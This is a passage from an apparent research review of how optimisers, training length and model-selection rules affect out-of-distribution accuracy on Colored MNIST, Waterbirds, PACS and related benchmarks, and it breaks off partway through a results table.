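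On Colored MNIST, colour fills the whole digit and predicts the training labels better than shape, so it probably resembles the bright pixel. If so, Adam should have an advantage there. The same theory makes the two explanations harder to separate, because an optimiser that learns weak features late will seem not to learn them at all if training is short. In the pixel experiment, though, SGD's accuracy had levelled off, so it would probably not have matched Adam's even with more training.

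Results on text conflict. Vasudeva and colleagues report that Adam had better worst-group accuracy than SGD on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity. On a version of the same dataset, Naganuma and colleagues found a large difference in the other direction. Among the ten models with the best validation accuracy, Momentum SGD averaged 50.1% and Adam 33.1%. Tuning may partly explain the conflict. Adam usually needs very low learning rates to fine-tune a language model, near the bottom of the range that Naganuma and colleagues searched. That range, which was too low for SGD on Colored MNIST, may have been mostly too high for Adam on text.

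#### The deeper network

Naganuma and colleagues also compared Momentum SGD and Adam on Colored MNIST with ResNet-20, a deeper network. They report average test accuracies of 11.0% for Momentum SGD and 10.1% for Adam, against 12.9% and 16.1% with the small convolutional network, and conclude that the ranking reversed. But the two pairs of figures come from different ways of choosing models. The ResNet-20 figures are averages of the ten models with the best validation accuracy, while those for the small network are averages over the highest bin of validation accuracy. Comparing like with like gives a different picture:

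| Models averaged | Small network, Momentum SGD | Small network, Adam | ResNet-20, Momentum SGD | ResNet-20, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best by validation accuracy | 10.0% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 10.1% |
| Highest validation bin | 12.9% | 16.1% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| Ten best by test accuracy | 29.8% | 52.4% | 28.9% | 29.8% |

With the same selection rule, Adam is slightly ahead in the highest bin for both networks, although the standard deviations of 5 to 8 points are larger than the gaps. The ten best models by validation accuracy follow colour almost completely in every case. The reversal therefore comes mostly from mixing the two rules.

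The last row is better evidence that the network matters. Adam's lead shrinks from more than 20 points with the small network to one point with ResNet-20. Some of the original lead may have come from failed runs near 50%, so the smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean that ResNet-20 made less use of shape. ResNet-20 also used batches of 64 images, so 5,000 steps gave it at most half as many passes through the data as the small network. If the late gain depends on memorisation, these runs may have stopped too soon to show it.

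#### Colored MNIST without label noise

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* compares a wider set of optimisers on the variant of Colored MNIST in which colour matches the label in 99% of training images. The network has four fully connected layers and was trained for 500 steps, a tenth as many as in the experiments by Naganuma and colleagues. The results are averages over five runs.

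The paper reports accuracy separately for the majority group, where colour matches the label as it usually does in training, and the minority group, where it doesn't. All the optimisers were almost perfect on the majority group. On the minority group, Muon did better than normalised momentum descent and Signum, which both took much longer to improve. Like Muon, these two methods use momentum and fix the size of each update. Normalised momentum descent divides the whole gradient by its length, while Signum keeps only the sign of each parameter's averaged gradient and so resembles Adam. There was no clear difference between Adam and Shampoo, which, like Muon, works on whole weight matrices.

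These results count against a simple rule that equalising the steps of individual parameters makes a network use shape, because Signum does this and still fell behind Muon. The comparison did not include ordinary SGD, so the results don't show whether Adam beats it. They also can't show the effect of memorising flipped labels, since this variant apparently has no flipped labels.

#### Theory with label noise

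Label noise might make the optimisers behave differently after a network has fitted its training data. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) analyses this stage mathematically. Noise in the labels keeps nudging the parameters, and the network slowly drifts towards solutions where the loss curves less sharply. With SGD, the drift reduces the sum of the curvatures along all the parameters, while with Adam it reduces the sum of their square roots. Curvatures of 4 and 0 have the same sum as curvatures of 2 and 2, but their square roots add up to 2 instead of 2.83. Adam would therefore drift towards the first solution, which concentrates the curvature in one parameter.

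The theory assumes fresh label noise at every step. In Colored MNIST, some labels are flipped once, before training. A network that has memorised the flipped labels has almost no remaining error to drive further updates, so the drift the theory describes could be weak or absent.

### An experiment that would decide

To separate the effect of timing from that of the features learned, researchers would need to compare the optimisers at equal training accuracy instead of after an equal number of steps. They should give each optimiser its own range of learning rates, up to the point where training becomes unstable, and train until the network has fitted nearly all its labels. Weight decay and batch size should be the same throughout. They could save a checkpoint when training accuracy passes 85%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and compare test accuracy at each level.

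They should do this on the original dataset and on a copy without label noise, keeping the colour-flip rates the same. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Main difference between Adam and SGD | With 25% label noise | Without label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Same test accuracy at the same training accuracy | Same test accuracy at the same training accuracy |
| Which features the network uses | Adam higher | Adam higher |
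| How far memorised flipped labels affect new images | Optimisers differ | Little or no difference |

Average test accuracy can rise even if the model does not use shape, so the researchers should report test and validation accuracy for each of the four combinations of colour and digit class.

Training accuracy should also be split by group. At 90% training accuracy, a network that memorised images without regard to shape would have fitted about a third of the exceptions to the colour rule, whether their labels were correct or flipped. A network that was starting to use shape would have fitted more of the correctly labelled ones. The order in which the groups are fitted should be measured for every optimiser, since noisy labels aren't always fitted last. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports that noisy labels were fitted ahead of clean ones, with a larger lead when fewer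 labels were noisy.

Two more comparisons would show which part of Adam matters. The first is normalised SGD, which divides the whole gradient by its length. Its updates don't shrink as the loss falls, but their relative sizes across parameters stay the same as in SGD. If it produced the same late rise in test accuracy as Adam, rescaling each parameter's update separately would not be necessary for the effect. The second is Adam with ε increased in stages and the learning rate raised to keep the speed of training similar. Naganuma and colleagues found in a separate test that a larger ε brought Adam's out-of-distribution accuracy closer to that of Momentum SGD. If the same happened on Colored MNIST at equal training accuracy, the per-parameter rescaling would be the likely cause.

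## Does longer training help under other distribution shifts?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it is later used on. Reversed colours are an unusual kind, so Naganuma and colleagues also compared early stopping with the last epoch on three image datasets with more ordinary shifts. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Office-Home also groups its images by style, and VLCS combines photographs from four sources. For each dataset, the networks trained on all the groups except one, which served as the test environment.

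On PACS, runs that lost validation accuracy after the early-stopping point also lost test accuracy. The drop was larger with SGD than with Adam, which changed little. Results on Office-Home were similar. On VLCS, SGD lost about as much test accuracy as validation accuracy. The VLCS results for adaptive optimisers were widely scattered and, if anything, slightly favoured longer training. The best model from every optimiser had a test accuracy above 99% on VLCS, which leaves little room for differences.

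As on Colored MNIST, fluctuation could produce these signs without any lasting change if test accuracy on PACS rises and falls with validation accuracy. The results are therefore better evidence that the two accuracies move together than that long training does harm.

SGD still outperformed Adam at the end of training, although its test accuracy had fallen more. On PACS, the ten models with the best validation accuracy averaged 85.0% test accuracy with SGD and 82.4% with Adam. On Office-Home, they averaged 62.6% with SGD and 60.1% with Adam. Stopping earlier would probably have widened SGD's lead.

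A non-adaptive optimiser had the best test score on 10 of the study's 12 combinations of dataset and network. Some margins are tiny, such as 0.14 points on VLCS and 0.25 on PACS, and the largest is 13 points, on CivilComments. When Naganuma and colleagues instead chose models by validation accuracy, they counted non-adaptive optimisers as better on 11 of the 12. That count includes Colored MNIST, where SGD led by only 0.3 points and almost all its models relied on colour.

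The two exceptions among the best test scores are Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, both with the small convolutional network. In Rotated MNIST, the test digits are turned by an angle missing from the training data, and no feature is reversed. The best scores were 90.0% for SGD, 95.4% for Momentum SGD and 96.4% for Adam, which is consistent with the optimizers training at different speeds. Naganuma and colleagues had raised the limit on this dataset to 100,000 steps because the training loss was still too high. They left Colored MNIST at 5,000, which adds to the suspicion that SGD had too little time there.

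They also describe three ways in which test accuracy can rise with validation accuracy across models, none of which fits Colored MNIST. On PACS, test accuracy rises faster at the top of the validation range, so the last stage of tuning helps the most. On DomainNet, a larger collection of images in different styles, it rises steadily. On CivilComments, it levels off as validation accuracy increases.

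### Training for ten times as long

Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021) make the clearest case for longer training outside Colored MNIST in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*. They trained networks long after validation accuracy levelled off, which they call late stopping, and found that test accuracy often kept improving.

Sakai and colleagues' test images show familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. One of their four datasets has five household objects, including a cup and a stuffed dolphin, under five kinds of lighting. A network might train on cups in white and red light and dolphins in green and blue light, then have to recognise a cup in green light. Every object and every kind of light appears in training, but some combinations appear only at test. The other datasets vary the position of a handwritten digit or the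 orientation of toy vehicles and computer-generated cars. Each dataset has three versions, with few, some or most of the combinations in training.

They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with Adam for either 100 or 1,000 passes through the data. In preliminary experiments, 100 passes had been enough for validation accuracy to converge. Training for 1,000 passes gave higher mean test accuracy in 9 of the 12 cases, and the largest gain was 22.2 percentage points.

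Sakai and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from spurious correlation, but the two can overlap. Suppose each light appears with only two of the five objects in training. A network that uses only the light can then predict the object correctly half the time, instead of a fifth. At test time, the same predictions are always wrong, because each light appears only with the other three objects.

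The labels contain no deliberate noise, which is the important difference from Colored MNIST. The object predicts every training label, so a network can rely less on the light without losing validation accuracy. On Colored MNIST, a network that follows colour has to lose some validation accuracy to improve its test accuracy, even if it switches to shape as efficiently as possible.

Early stopping fails on Colored MNIST because it selects the checkpoint that relies more on colour. On a plateau like the one in the lighting experiment, the validation score gives almost no basis for choosing between checkpoints. The validation set there had only 200 images, so a single image changes the score by half a point, and chance can decide which of hundreds of similar checkpoints scores highest. Choosing a later one has little downside except computing time, but the longest runs took about a week.

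Some of the gain may have come from tuning. Sakai and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each length of training, using test accuracy in a separate trial, so the short and long runs could also differ in learning rate. Their learning curves for the lighting dataset are better evidence that longer training helps, because test accuracy was still climbing within the same runs after validation accuracy had converged. The experiments used only Adam, so they don't show whether SGD would have produced the same late gain.

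The cause of the improvement is less clear. Sakai and colleagues suggest that it comes from individual neurons responding to one kind of object regardless of the conditions. But with late stopping, their measure of this property rose in only six of the 12 cases. Test accuracy improved in five of those six and in four of the other six.

### Fitting noisy labels in satellite images

Noisy labels can make long training less useful even when the test data do not reverse a feature's link to the label. For example, Sanyal and colleagues found a negative relation between validation and test accuracy on their version of Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label is weaker in the noise-free test images but not reversed.

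The paper's appendix gives the strength of the link as 0.35 and 0.7 in the two training environments and 0.1 at test. The wording is ambiguous, but the numbers fit the description of a weaker link if they are the shares of images whose colour depends on the label, with random colours for the rest. Colour would then match the label in 67.5% and 85% of training images and 55% of test images. (If the numbers were simply the shares of matching images, the test colours would be reversed after all.)

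On this reading, a network that used only colour would score about 76% on validation images and 55% at test. Adding random errors would lower both scores towards 50%, whereas on the original dataset they would raise the test score. The negative relation that Sanyal and colleagues found therefore can't come merely from networks following colour less consistently. It must involve how much the networks used shape, or how memorised labels affected their other predictions.

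Sanyal and colleagues ran a second experiment on satellite photographs from the Functional Map of the World dataset. They selected five types of object and paired each with a region of the world, so that 90% of the training images followed the pairing. They also corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5. The test images came from a later period and did not have the artificial pairing. They trained about 400 networks with different designs, widths, learning rates and weight decay.

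| Training data and networks | Relation between validation and test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noisy labels, all fitted | Negative |
| Noisy labels, not all fitted | Positive, but weaker than without noise |
| No added noise, all labels fitted | Positive |
| Noisy labels, no pairing of region and object | Almost none |

Neither noise nor the spurious correlation produced a negative relation on its own. The arithmetic of Colored MNIST doesn't easily explain this result. If Sanyal and colleagues added the noise after pairing regions with objects, as their description suggests, it affected both features equally. The object would still predict the training labels better than the region, so selecting for the highest validation accuracy should favour the object. Memorisation is therefore a more plausible cause than a higher score for the spurious rule.

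The second row of the table gives only indirect support for early stopping. It combines networks that stopped early with narrower and more strongly regularised ones, so it does not isolate the effect of training time. A positive relation between validation and test accuracy also shows only that validation accuracy is useful for ranking those networks, not that they had higher test accuracy than the networks that fitted all the training data. On the original Colored MNIST, validation accuracy is a poor guide to test accuracy even before memorisation begins.

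#### How memorisation could do harm

Sanyal and colleagues explain the harm with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and chooses the class by the sign of the total. Some features determine the true label, and the rest are irrelevant. The useful features can't account for a flipped label, so the classifier has to put weight on irrelevant ones to fit it. These weights may make little difference on new data of the same kind, but they can cause errors if the irrelevant features shift.

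Suppose the classifier gives 20 irrelevant features a weight of 0.1 each, and a shift moves each feature by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 20 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is enough to flip the prediction for any positive example that scored between 0 and 0.5. With 40 such features, the score would fall by 1.

The theorem allows the shift to vary randomly around its average. For a positive example with a small enough score, the probability of a reversed answer is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

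Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Here k is the number of irrelevant features the model uses, τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, and C is the largest positive score. γ measures how strongly the average shift opposes those weights, and σ measures the random variation in the shift. When the shift opposes the weights strongly enough, using more irrelevant features makes a reversed answer more likely.

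Sanyal and colleagues ran a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, and flipped 20% of the training labels. Adding more training data raised validation accuracy but lowered test accuracy. Without the label noise, it raised both. The simulation is a severe test, however, because they chose the direction of the shift after training to oppose the classifier's weights, whereas a natural shift isn't tailored to a particular model. When they made the shift oppose the weights less directly, the two accuracies were positively correlated again.

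In the linear theory, the classifier's useful rule is already correct, and memorisation can only interfere with it. On the original Colored MNIST, however, memorisation interferes with a rule that is usually wrong on the test set.

### Accuracy on the worst group

Training length can greatly affect worst-group accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compared short and long training on three datasets. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities' faces, and few of the men are blond. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and pairs with words such as "never" are often labelled "contradiction".

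They compared ERM with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest average loss of any group. Group DRO requires knowing the group of every training example. In the table, "short" means a small, fixed number of passes through the data, and "full" means training until the network fits nearly all the training labels. Each cell gives average test accuracy, then worst-group test accuracy.

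| Method and length of training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, short | 93.8% / 6.7% | 94.6% / 25.0% | 82.8% / 66.0% |
| ERM, full | 97.3% / 60.0% | 94.8% / 41.1% | 82.5% / 65.7% |
| Group DRO, short | 93.2% / 86.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| Group DRO, full | 97.4% / 76.9% | 94.7% / 41.1% | 82.0% / 66.4% |

Long training was harmful for group DRO. On CelebA, it more than halved worst-group accuracy while raising average accuracy by 2.9 points. Choosing between the two networks by average accuracy would therefore have favored the one that did much worse on its weakest group. Validation and test accuracy conflict in a similar way on Colored MNIST, but there the later checkpoint has the lower validation accuracy and the higher test accuracy.

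Sagawa and colleagues attribute the harm to the network's ability to fit all the training images. Once it classifies them all correctly, every group has a loss close to zero, and group DRO no longer has a weak group to improve. The network can fit a rare group by memorising its few examples, which doesn't guarantee that it will classify new ones correctly. Early stopping prevents this by ending training while group DRO is still giving the rare group extra weight.

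A strong penalty on the size of the weights had a similar effect. Sagawa and colleagues raised it from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, and worst-group accuracy with group DRO rose to 84.6% and 86.7%, respectively. The penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

Early stopping alone lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 6.7%, compared with 60.0% after full training. The strong penalty also lowered it, to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA. A network that can't fit every image will make some errors, and under ERM these fall in the smallest group because they add little to the average loss.

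The ERM results on Waterbirds therefore resemble the late gain on Colored MNIST. In both, the network learns the common pattern first, and fitting the exceptions later improves its accuracy on new exceptions. But on Waterbirds, average accuracy also rose, from 93.8% to 97.3%. Waterbirds has no deliberately flipped labels, so a network can fit the exceptions by recognising the bird, which also helps on ordinary images. Stopping training when average validation accuracy peaked would probably have allowed most of this improvement.

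*What You See is What You Get* (2022) gives further evidence that long training makes accuracy on rare groups less predictable. Its experiments on CelebA added noise to the updates to protect the privacy of the training data. The gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group widened with more training, a weaker penalty on the weights or less privacy noise. In some runs the gap began to widen very early, and worst-group test accuracy fluctuated strongly from one pass over the training data to the next.

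A model can improve even as the gap between its training and test accuracy widens. In the ERM runs by Sagawa and colleagues on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 14.2% in the short run to 99.9% in the full run on training images, and from 25.0% to 41.1% on test images. Worst-group training accuracy therefore went from 10.8 points below test accuracy to 58.8 points above it.

### How often do the two accuracies conflict in real data?

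Early stopping is a reasonable default if validation and test accuracy usually rise together. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the main evidence that they do. It found strong positive correlations between the two on new versions of the standard image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose. The correlations held across network types, settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. On these datasets, longer training that improves validation accuracy usually improves test accuracy by a predictable amount.

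Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found negative correlations in several real datasets. In some cases, a model could reach high test accuracy only if its validation accuracy was lower. They point out that researchers who keep only the models with the best validation scores will never see such cases.

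The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. If networks differ mainly in how well they recognise objects, better networks will score higher on every distribution, and the correlation will be positive even if they all rely somewhat on the background. A negative correlation can appear only if the networks differ in how much they rely on the background. A positive correlation among similar networks is therefore weak evidence that spurious features are harmless.

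The disagreement may also come from the choice of test data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that relying on spurious features does little harm on most popular benchmarks. If so, that would also explain why ERM often matches or beats methods designed to avoid such features. Olawale Salaudeen, the paper's first author, warns in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* against assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

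A later version of the paper recommends looking for datasets with natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can suddenly change the relationship between a feature and a label. Such datasets would be better tests of robustness, but researchers could not use them to estimate how often harmful shifts occur, because they would have chosen datasets that contain one. If most shifts in practice resemble those Miller and colleagues studied, validation accuracy would still usually be a good guide.

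#### Conflicts hidden in an average

Validation and test accuracy can be positively correlated across models on the whole test set but negatively correlated on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such parts in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on each dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimisation method to select a subset of a given size on which the correlation was as low as possible. They measured the final correlation on models not used for the selection.

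The table gives the largest subset they found for each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Size of subset | Share of test data |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, two test hospitals | 35,000 and 60,000 | 27% and 41% |
| VLCS | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 250 | 6% |

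On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full test set and −0.60 for the selected subset. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions, including an enlarged region around the heart. The small subset for PACS is consistent with the ordinary behaviour of PACS in the early-stopping experiments, although the two studies held out different styles for testing.

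One objection is that a search for negative correlations will find some by chance. The separate set of models and two comparisons partly address this. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation close to zero, so the method was not just selecting difficult images.

The size of a subset can still overstate how many images better models do worse on. An image that every model classifies correctly adds the same amount to every model's score, so it has almost no effect on the correlation. If better models did worse on 100 images and every model got another 900 right, all 1,000 images together would still show a negative correlation. The 77% for chest X-rays is therefore not the share of patients for whom better models are worse.

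Wrong labels in the test data are another possible cause. A more accurate model is more likely to be marked wrong on a mislabelled image, while a weaker model may match the wrong label by mistake. The comparison with frequently misclassified images doesn't fully rule this out. Salaudeen and colleagues first wrote in their abstract that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of combining different examples, but the published version has the more cautious "can be".

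A gain under one shift may not carry over to another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines this for language models on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It compares scores on pairs of shifted test sets after removing the part of each score that accuracy on ordinary test data predicts. The remaining correlation was positive for some pairs and negative for others, and its sign for the same pair could differ between models. Similarly, a Colored MNIST checkpoint that does better with reversed colours could do worse with rotated digits, so a late gain on one test set is not enough to recommend longer training in general.

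## How should a model be chosen when the validation data share the spurious correlation?

Practitioners usually train many models with different learning rates, penalties, random seeds and stopping points, then keep one. On Colored MNIST, the rule for choosing that model can matter more than the training method. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz searched 20 settings of IRM for DomainBed, test accuracy was 10.1% with one selection rule and 65.2% with another.

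### DomainBed's three selection methods

Training-domain validation holds out part of each training environment, pools the held-out images and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the test data resemble the training data.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation scores each setting on an environment that the model has not seen. With two training environments, the practitioner trains a model on each, scores it on the other, and averages the two scores. The practitioner then uses the setting with the best average to train a final model on both environments. This method assumes that the training and test environments come from the same population.

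Oracle selection keeps the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it for comparison but don't consider it a valid way to benchmark a method, because a real user would not have these data. They allow each method only 20 queries to the data, one for the final checkpoint of each hyperparameter setting.

They applied all three selection methods to each random search of 20 settings and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. The table gives the test accuracy of four of the nine training methods in the environment with reversed colours. Group DRO here gives more weight to the training environment with the higher loss, and MMD penalises differences in the distribution of the network's features between environments.

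| Training method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% (±0.0) | 10.0% (±0.1) | 30.0% (±0.3) |
| IRM | 10.1% (±0.2) | 10.0% (±0.2) | 65.2% (±0.8) |
| Group DRO | 10.0% (±0.0) | 10.2% (±0.1) | 37.4% (±1.9) |
| MMD | 10.5% (±0.2) | 22.8% (±10.5) | 50.2% (±0.3) |

With training-domain validation, all nine methods had test accuracies between 10.0% and 10.5%. IRM's search contained much better models, but selection by validation accuracy was bound to reject them. Up to 75% test accuracy, each gain of 6.5 points at test lowers the highest possible validation accuracy by one point, so a model that scores 65.2% at test can score at most 76.5% on the validation images. A model that follows the colour rule scores 85% on those images, and one such model in the search is enough to keep the better ones from being selected. Tuning IRM more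 carefully would not help, because the better models would be rejected for the same reason.

The selection method also changes which training method looks best. Averaged over DomainBed's seven datasets, IRM is a point behind ERM with training-domain validation (66.0% against 67.0%) and slightly ahead with oracle selection (69.2% against 68.9%). Colored MNIST alone causes this reversal. Averaged over the other six datasets, ERM leads by 1.1 points with training-domain validation and 1.8 points with oracle selection.

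### Why holding out an environment does not help

Leave-one-domain-out validation still favours the colour rule on Colored MNIST, even though it tests models in an environment they weren't trained on. The practitioner can hold out only the environments they have, and colour predicts the label in the same direction in both. A model that learns the colour rule in one environment scores 80% when tested at a colour-flip rate of 0.2 and 90% at 0.1. The average is 85%, the same as the colour rule scores with training-domain validation. The shape rule scores 75% in both environments.

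A further problem for IRM is that each trial model trains on a single environment, so the penalty is computed without a second environment for comparison. A network that follows colour with the right confidence for that one environment incurs no penalty. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well the same hyperparameters would work with two environments.

The large spread in MMD's results suggests that its 22.8% is not a real exception. Two repetitions at 10% and one at about 48% would produce almost exactly the reported mean and standard error. In that case, the network that scored 48% would have done no better than guessing.

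DomainBed's other two tests show that leave-one-domain-out can also fail when one training environment has reversed colours. When the test environment has a colour-flip rate of 0.1, the training environments have rates of 0.2 and 0.9. A model trained only on the 0.2 environment learns the colour rule and scores 10% on the 0.9 environment. A model trained only on the 0.9 environment learns the reversed rule and scores 20% on the 0.2 environment. A setting that trains well therefore averages about 15%, while one that fails to train scores about 50% and is selected instead.

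The results fit this account. With leave-one-domain-out validation, ERM scored 46.0% and 46.6% on these two tests, compared with about 73% with training-domain validation. No trial model trained on the pooled data, where shape predicts the label better than color does.

### Early stopping makes the same choice within one run

Early stopping picks the checkpoint from a single run with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training domains, so it discards later checkpoints with lower validation accuracy even if they do better on the test data.

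Turning off early stopping is not enough if the practitioner still compares the finished runs by validation accuracy, because runs that improved late on the test images will tend to have lower validation accuracy. In the experiments by Naganuma and colleagues, this comparison favoured models that relied on colour for every optimiser, even at the end of training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also exclude early stopping from oracle selection, but for a different reason. Scoring every checkpoint on test data would greatly increase the number of queries, and with enough queries a search can fit the test set.

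### Why "train longer" is not a solution

A practitioner might respond by always keeping the last checkpoint, but whether this helps depends on the colour-flip rate in deployment, which the practitioner doesn't know. A fixed model's accuracy changes linearly with this rate, so we can calculate the rate above which a model with lower validation accuracy becomes the better choice. The table compares three such models with the colour rule, using the earlier model of a network that copies labels from similar training images.

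| Alternative to the colour rule | Validation accuracy | Better than the colour rule when the colour-flip rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| Shape rule | 75% | 25% |
| Copying labels from images of the same colour and digit class | 78.2% | 32% |
| Colour rule with random errors | Below 85% | 50% |

The average colour-flip rate in training is 15%. If it rose to 20% in use, all three alternatives would do worse than the colour rule. If longer training just adds random errors, it helps only when colour predicts the label worse than chance. The practitioner would need to know how far the correlation will change and what longer training does to the network.

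They would also need to know when to stop. Validation accuracy is level or falling during the late gain, and ordinary overfitting looks the same on a validation curve. Even a well-timed stop might achieve little, since the copying model's 33.3% test accuracy is still worse than guessing.

### Choosing models whose features are stable

If the training data come with environment labels, the practitioner can measure how much a model's features change between environments. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes choosing the model with the highest value of

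Acc − r₀V,

where Acc is validation accuracy and V is the model's variation. To calculate V, the method takes each feature in the layer before the classifier and compares its distribution between environments, separately for each label. The distance between two distributions is their total variation, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The method takes the largest distance for each feature and averages over all features.

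The weight r₀ sets how much accuracy the practitioner will give up for stability. Its ideal value depends on the unknown test environment, so the paper estimates it as

r₀ = (standard deviation of Acc) / (standard deviation of V),

using only models whose validation accuracy is within ten points of the best.

The criterion is used because a feature that varies a little between training environments may vary much more elsewhere. The paper calls the relation between these two amounts of variation an expansion function and proves that it limits how much worse a model can do in new environments. On Colored MNIST the function multiplies the variation by a constant. Among images with label 1, 90% are red in one training environment and 80% in the other, so the variation of colour is 0.1. Only 10% are red in the test environment, so including it raises the variation to 0.8, eight times as much.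 The variation of shape is zero across all three environments.

The paper tested the criterion on three collections of photographs and drawings. For each test environment, it trained 200 networks with ERM and four other methods. Training lasted either 2,500 or 5,000 steps, so using the criterion to choose a network also meant choosing how long to train.

| Dataset | Test accuracy, chosen by validation accuracy | Test accuracy, chosen by the criterion |
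|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91% | 86.57% |
| Office-Home | 67.09% | 68.09% |
| VLCS | 75.69% | 76.32% |

The criterion did better in nine of the twelve test environments, worse in one and the same in two. These gains are useful, but validation accuracy is already a reasonable guide on these datasets. For Colored MNIST, the paper reports only correlations, not the test accuracy of a model chosen by the criterion. Models with lower variation had higher test accuracy, as the theory predicts. However, models with lower validation accuracy also had higher test accuracy, so the accuracy term in the criterion favours the wrong models.

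A simple calculation suggests that the two terms could cancel. Suppose the candidates differ only in how often they follow colour when it disagrees with shape, and treat each model's prediction as its only feature. The colour rule has an accuracy of 0.85 and a variation of 0.1, the shape rule has 0.75 and 0, and the other candidates lie on a straight line between them. Accuracy and variation then have the same standard deviation, so r₀ is 1 and every candidate gets the same score, 0.75.

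An exact tie is unlikely with real networks, which have many features (2,048 in these experiments), but without a tie the choice could depend on incidental details, such as how many features encode colour. The criterion also ignores the weight that the classifier gives each feature, so it would penalise a network that encodes colour but predicts from shape. Choosing by variation alone would not work either, because a network that ignores the image has no variation.

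Any such criterion needs the spurious feature to vary between training environments. It does not vary in an example from the paper, where every training image with label 0 has a red background, every one with label 1 has a blue background, and the colours are reversed outside the training data. The training data then don't show whether the task is to recognise digits or colours, so any selection method would need outside knowledge to determine this.

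### Can IRM's penalty serve as a criterion?

IRM's penalty also measures stability across environments, so a practitioner might choose a model with a low penalty and reasonable accuracy. However, Kamath and colleagues show that a predictor can have zero penalty and still use colour.

The practical version of IRM checks only whether scaling the network's output up or down would reduce the loss in each environment. With squared loss and labels of −1 and 1, the penalty in an environment is zero when the average of the squared output equals the average of the output times the label. Both averages change linearly with the colour-flip rate. A predictor with zero penalty at two different rates therefore has zero penalty at every rate, so adding more training environments of this kind can't reveal that it uses colour.

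The practical version of IRM finds the shape-only predictor at the original Colored MNIST rates. It fails in the counterexample with 10% label noise, where ERM had a higher test loss than the shape-only predictor. The table adds this version of IRM to that comparison. The outputs are on a scale from −1 to 1 and point towards the label indicated by shape.

| Predictor | Output when colour agrees with shape | Output when colour disagrees | Squared loss at test |
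|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Practical version of IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The IRM predictor depends on colour even more than the ERM predictor does, and has the highest test loss. Its answers still follow shape, but they would start to reverse if colour influenced them slightly more. A low penalty is therefore only limited evidence that a model has stopped using colour.

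### Balancing the validation set

Another approach keeps accuracy as the criterion but removes the correlation from the validation images. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) does this using environment labels but no colour labels.

They first train a network to guess which environment an image came from, using the image's features and label. Once the label is known, only colour differs systematically between the environments, so the features that help should encode colour. Then, for each validation image, they find the image with the most similar features but the opposite label, and add both to a new set. For example, they pair a red digit labelled 1 with a red digit labelled 0.

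If the pairing works perfectly, the colour rule is right about one image in each pair and scores 50%. The shape rule still scores 75%, because the label noise does not depend on colour. Colour therefore does not predict the label in the new set, even though the set comes entirely from the training environments.

The method relies on a weak signal. With colour-flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2, even the best possible guesser would identify the environment correctly only 55% of the time. If the rates were equal, encoding colour would not help the network, and the pairing would fail.

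Li and colleagues followed DomainBed's protocol and tested the balanced validation set both on its own and with the training images paired in the same way. The table includes V-REx, a method that penalises differences in loss between environments.

| Training method | Ordinary validation | Balanced validation | Balanced validation and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% (±0.1) | 30.7% (±1.1) | 69.7% (±1.5) |
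| IRM | 10.2% (±0.3) | 40.1% (±5.2) | 67.6% (±1.5) |
| V-REx | 10.2% (±0.0) | 49.9% (±5.0) | 68.3% (±0.3) |

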